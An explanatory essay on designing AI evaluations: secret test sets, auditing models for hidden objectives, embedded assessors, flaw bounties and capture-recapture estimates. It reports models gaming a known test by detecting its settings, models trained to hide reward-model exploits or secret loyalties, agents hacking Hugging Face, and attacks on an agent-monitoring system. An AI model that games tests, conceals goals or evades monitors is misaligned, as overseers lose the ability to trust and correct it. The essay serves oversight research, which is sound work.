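Suppose one developer's model handles 90% of possible tasks properly and another's handles 50%. If the evaluator draws one random task separately for each, the better model scores higher only 45% of the time, so a single random task is a poor basis for blocking a release. With 20 tasks each, the better model scores higher more than 99% of the time, but the evaluator reveals its list of tasks 20 times as fast.

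Giving every company the same tasks makes the comparison fairer. But companies release models at different times, so those that release later may learn which tasks earlier ones faced. The Fed plans to reduce volatility by averaging banks' stress-test results over two years, starting in 2028, but AI developers may replace a model several times in that period.

Keeping test questions secret takes work. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build video games, hides its scoring software during each run and never releases its reference solutions. Every released file contains a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers exclude the file from training data if they choose to. The researchers also asked the AI models to reproduce file names and other details from the tasks, and the models did no better than chance.

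Agents can also learn how a test works without seeing its answers. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns that agents can exploit predictable simulated users or patterns in a simulated environment. It recommends keeping some environments hidden and regularly refreshing private tests.

Hidden tests can expose this kind of specialization. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised programs to score better on a known test setup. Nobody told them to game the test, but some programs checked for its exact settings and ran specially tuned code only when those settings were present. About 30% of the improvements didn't carry over to setups the models hadn't seen. The hidden setups caught shortcuts on a known kind of task, which is easier than finding a new kind of failure.

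### Who checks the evaluator?

A secret test can contain mistakes or political bias that outsiders can't see. CAISI published its measure of Chinese Communist Party narratives, so outsiders could criticize it. A company that fails a secret test also needs a way to appeal.

A regulator could give an independent auditor the full list of tasks and the rules for drawing from it. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list in advance, a short code that would reveal any later change. Once it had stopped using the tasks, it could release them. Each release would show developers more of what the evaluator tends to ask, so the regulator would have to keep adding new kinds of test.

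## What can laboratories and auditors do beyond the required tests?

A surprise test can only make a developer prepare for failures that somebody has already imagined. To find other failures, somebody has to examine a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, recommend red-teaming first, to learn how a system fails, and benchmarks later. They run evaluations for a living, so they benefit if companies agree, but the order makes sense because nobody can write a benchmark for a failure they don't know about.

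### Auditing without a list

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots, and to keep quiet about it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data identified the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

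Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as deferring to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked as follows:

1. It chatted with the model, and could change the model's standing instructions or hold long conversations with it.
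2. In some runs it also had an extra tool.
3. After writing 25,000 tokens (word-pieces), it made ten guesses about the planted behavior.
4. Another AI model checked whether any of the guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool has a helper model write varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examine a model's internals did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%.

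These rates probably overstate the agent's ability. It was told that there was a planted behavior to find, and a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real auditor would have to check all ten. The best tool also helped mainly with models trained on documents describing their behavior, and much less with models trained on example conversations, which seems closer to how a chatbot picks up a habit like flattery. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably find more.

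Anthropic has used a similar tool, Petri, as part of its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to the company's announcement that it was donating the tool. A researcher describes a situation, an "auditor" model acts it out with simulated users and software, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Testing an idea takes Anthropic only minutes of hands-on work.

Petri depends on the situations people give it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent transcripts from 106 standard situations, mostly involving opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The agent's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but the effect varied a lot by behavior.

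| Planted behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

A standard set of situations can narrow the search for failures, much as a required test can. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and changes that make tests harder for a model to recognize.

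Auditors can also look for one kind of failure across every possible topic. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for all the subjects a model refuses to discuss. They wrote the first words of the model's answer, as if it were about to list forbidden topics, and had the model continue. They then removed duplicates and had the model write six requests about each new topic. If the model refused at least half the time, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it to start another list.

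They first tried the search on Tulu 3, a small model whose developers had published the 36 topics they trained it to refuse. Within 1,000 prompts, the search found 30 of them (the paper's abstract gives 31). Asking the model directly what it wouldn't discuss found 28 and took fewer prompts. The search was more useful on a version of DeepSeek's R1, where it revealed politically sensitive topics that asking directly had missed.

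The company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove Chinese censorship, and its fixed benchmark found none left. Rager and colleagues' open-ended search largely confirmed this for the full model but found censored topics in a compressed copy. They credit the open-ended method for this finding, although the benchmark might also have caught the problem if somebody had run it on the compressed copy. China's required test counts refusals on only 13 subjects, so a search like this could supplement it.

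All these methods take few resources to run. Most of the effort goes into working out which odd results matter, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often struggled with this even when it had good evidence from a tool.

### Who decides what outside assessors look at?

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat reported, Anthropic argued that no single team could explore every useful idea for a test. Outsiders bring different ideas, but companies often choose what they test. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended because the laboratories use their own methods, but each assessment covers a particular capability, such as hacking.

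Outsiders have also mostly tested models through an external connection, whereas an *embedded assessor* works inside the company with access to its staff, systems and documents. The evaluation organization Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, because the hack happened much earlier in development.

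Embedded assessors have already found new failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

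Assessments use company resources, including staff time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment can slow or displace other work, so even an open-ended search can reduce other testing.

OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. In November it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains what happens if its team wants to look further than agreed:

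- For six weeks from early December, the team reviews selected OpenAI tests for behavior such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It can also run some tests of its own.
- It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings.
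- OpenAI approves the team's members but doesn't pay Transluce.

Transluce therefore needs OpenAI's agreement to follow an unexpected lead beyond its existing access. Publishing OpenAI's refusals puts some pressure on the company, but readers may not learn what the team would have found. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people at OpenAI for four months, but all four of its areas concern whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the program fell far short of that.

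Anthropic has gone further by giving a METR team "employee-like" access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Broad access makes it easier to notice and pursue something unexpected, but the public may still see little of the evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing, as it did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

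In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors define their own metrics and adjust their scope as problems emerge. Their list of subjects includes social harms such as addiction to AI and AI helping people harm themselves. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with three areas that matter when companies use AI internally: monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can do, and model alignment. They want assessments to expand later to find more "unknown unknowns".

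The OpenAI pilots are closer to that narrower starting point. An assessor who spends four months reading AI agents' logs is unlikely to find age bias in hiring software or a lonely user who has grown dependent on a chatbot.

### Turning incidents into tests

Medical regulators learn from reports about products already in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports to an American database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. In another case, reports that medical devices had failed patients of some races led to new guidance on who should take part in trials. The second case is the better model for AI testing because the reports changed how companies would test later products.

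A chatbot developer could do something similar. Suppose users complain that a chatbot praises terrible business plans. The developer would:

1. reproduce the complaint;
2. vary it, for example by asking about medical decisions or continuing for 50 messages, to see how far the problem extends;
3. turn the variations into a test and run it on earlier versions to find out when the problem began;
4. run the test before every later release.

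Developers can easily skip the second step, but then they get a test for business plans instead of a test for flattery. Weidinger and colleagues give a similar example in which AI-written code works but users misunderstand it. Developers could then test both whether the code runs and whether people can understand it. Weidinger and colleagues also call Anthropic's Clio and the Allen Institute for AI's WildBench promising ways to base tests on real conversations.

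Users complain only about what they notice and dislike, so people who enjoy flattery may never report it. Developers therefore also need to sample ordinary conversations, which takes staff time and raises privacy problems.

#### Flaw bounties

A *flaw bounty* pays outsiders to find problems. In 2021 Twitter ran one for the software that cropped photos in users' feeds. Twitter had already tested the software for differences by race and sex when it released the code and offered a top prize of $3,500. The winner showed that the software favored faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out older and disabled people and favored Latin script over Arabic.

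Twitter paid a few thousand dollars in prizes and learned about kinds of bias that its earlier tests hadn't covered. Chatbots are harder for outsiders to test. Entrants in Twitter's contest could run the code on as many photos as they liked, while someone who gets a strange answer from a chatbot often can't show how common it is.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid for reports of jailbreaks, but a bounty limited to jailbreaks gives nobody a reason to report flattery. A broader bounty would pay for any serious failure that the developer can reproduce, though the developer would need staff to sort through many weak reports. Researchers also need legal protection when they test a product in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would make that protection conditional on following good practice.

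### Letting a tester's unease delay a release

A search achieves little if the company releases the product regardless. After GPT-4o's flattering update, OpenAI promised that testers' impressions could block a launch. For such a promise to survive a tight deadline, the company could adopt a rule like this:

1. Each tester states in writing whether they are comfortable with the release, and why.
2. Any objection pauses the release for three days.
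3. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date investigates and tries to turn the objection into a test.
4. The release goes ahead only after a named senior employee has answered the objection in writing.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar chain of responsibility for embedded assessors' findings, with serious unresolved concerns going to the board.

The main drawback is false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 5 of 100 updates have a serious problem, and testers object to four of those and to ten of the 95 good ones. The company would pause 14 times, for 42 days in total, to catch four bad updates. Because ten of the 14 objections would be false alarms, managers might start to ignore the testers. But the average delay would be less than half a day per update, which is a short delay given that a bad update could reach hundreds of millions of people. The evidence that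 such a rule would work comes mainly from the GPT-4o case.

### Setting aside time for the search

A developer can also reserve some evaluator time for failures that aren't on any list. In the earlier example with 100 evaluator-days, the law led the company to change its split from 50/50 to 80 days on bias and 20 on sycophancy. Suppose the company reserves 30 days for unlisted failures and spends them all on sycophancy. If the two problems matter equally to the public, the combined value of testing rises from 13.4 to 13.8, which recovers more than half of the loss. If bias matters twice as much, the reserve lowers the total value, but by less than 1%.

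In this example, a moderate reserve does little harm if it proves unnecessary. A real search would be less efficient, because nobody would know in advance to spend the 30 days on sycophancy. The case for a fixed share rests on reasoning like this, not on trials at AI companies.

The reserve should be people's time, since a company can often buy more computing. Weidinger and colleagues report that running the HELM test suite on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours of chip time for open ones. A large developer can easily afford that, but it can't quickly hire people who are good at inventing tests. The developer should also record how the reserved days are spent, because a team that is late with its required tests will be tempted to use them to catch up. Embedded assessors could have a similar allowance, such as one day a week to investigate anything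 they choose.

### How many failures are still unfound?

A team searching for unknown failures needs a way to decide when to stop. Software engineers have borrowed a method called *capture-recapture* from biologists, who use it to estimate animal populations. In a software inspection, several people independently check the same document or code for defects, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many they all missed.

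Suppose two teams audit a chatbot separately. The first finds 40 failures and the second finds 30, including 12 that the first also found. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all failures, and that came to 40, the total is 100. In general, the estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers each team found and m is the number both found. Here that gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

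With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the teams had happened to share 15 failures, the estimate would be 80 failures, 25 of them unseen, but if they had shared 10, it would be 120, with 60 unseen.

The method also assumes that the teams work independently and that, for each team, every failure is equally easy to find. The table shows what happens when these assumptions are wrong, using average results to remove the effect of chance.

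| Situation | True total | First team | Second team | Both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 100 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| There are 150 more failures that neither team can find | 250 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 42 | 192 |
| Half the failures are easy to find and half are hard | 1,000 | 602 | 602 | 475 | 763 | 34 | 271 |
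| Each team specializes in a different half of the failures | 100 | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 | 136 | 36 |

In the second row, both teams miss the same kind of failure. For example, they might test only short conversations, so neither can find failures that develop over weeks. Their results are the same as in the first row, so they can't tell from those results that the other 150 failures exist. Two teams that use the same auditing tool with the same standard situations could easily have this problem.

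The third row uses real success rates from Sheshadri and colleagues. With chat alone, their agent found the animal welfare behavior in 94% of runs but deference to users in only 27%. If half of all failures were as easy to find as the first and the other half were as hard to find as the second, two such agents would mostly find the same easy ones. The large overlap would suggest that they had found nearly everything, even though together they had missed more than a quarter of the failures.

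In the last row, one team is good at finding bias and the other at finding security flaws, so their findings rarely overlap and the estimate is too high. The estimate would also be too high if a company counted the same failure twice under different descriptions, such as "flatters users" and "praises bad ideas".

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) checked several versions of the method against real software inspections. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. An AI developer would therefore do better with several teams than with two, and should choose teams that use different methods to search the same product.

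Even then, the estimate covers only failures that at least one team had some chance of finding. A high estimate of remaining failures gives the company good reason to keep looking, but a low one is much weaker evidence that it can stop, especially if every team tested the chatbot for only a few weeks and users will talk to it for years.
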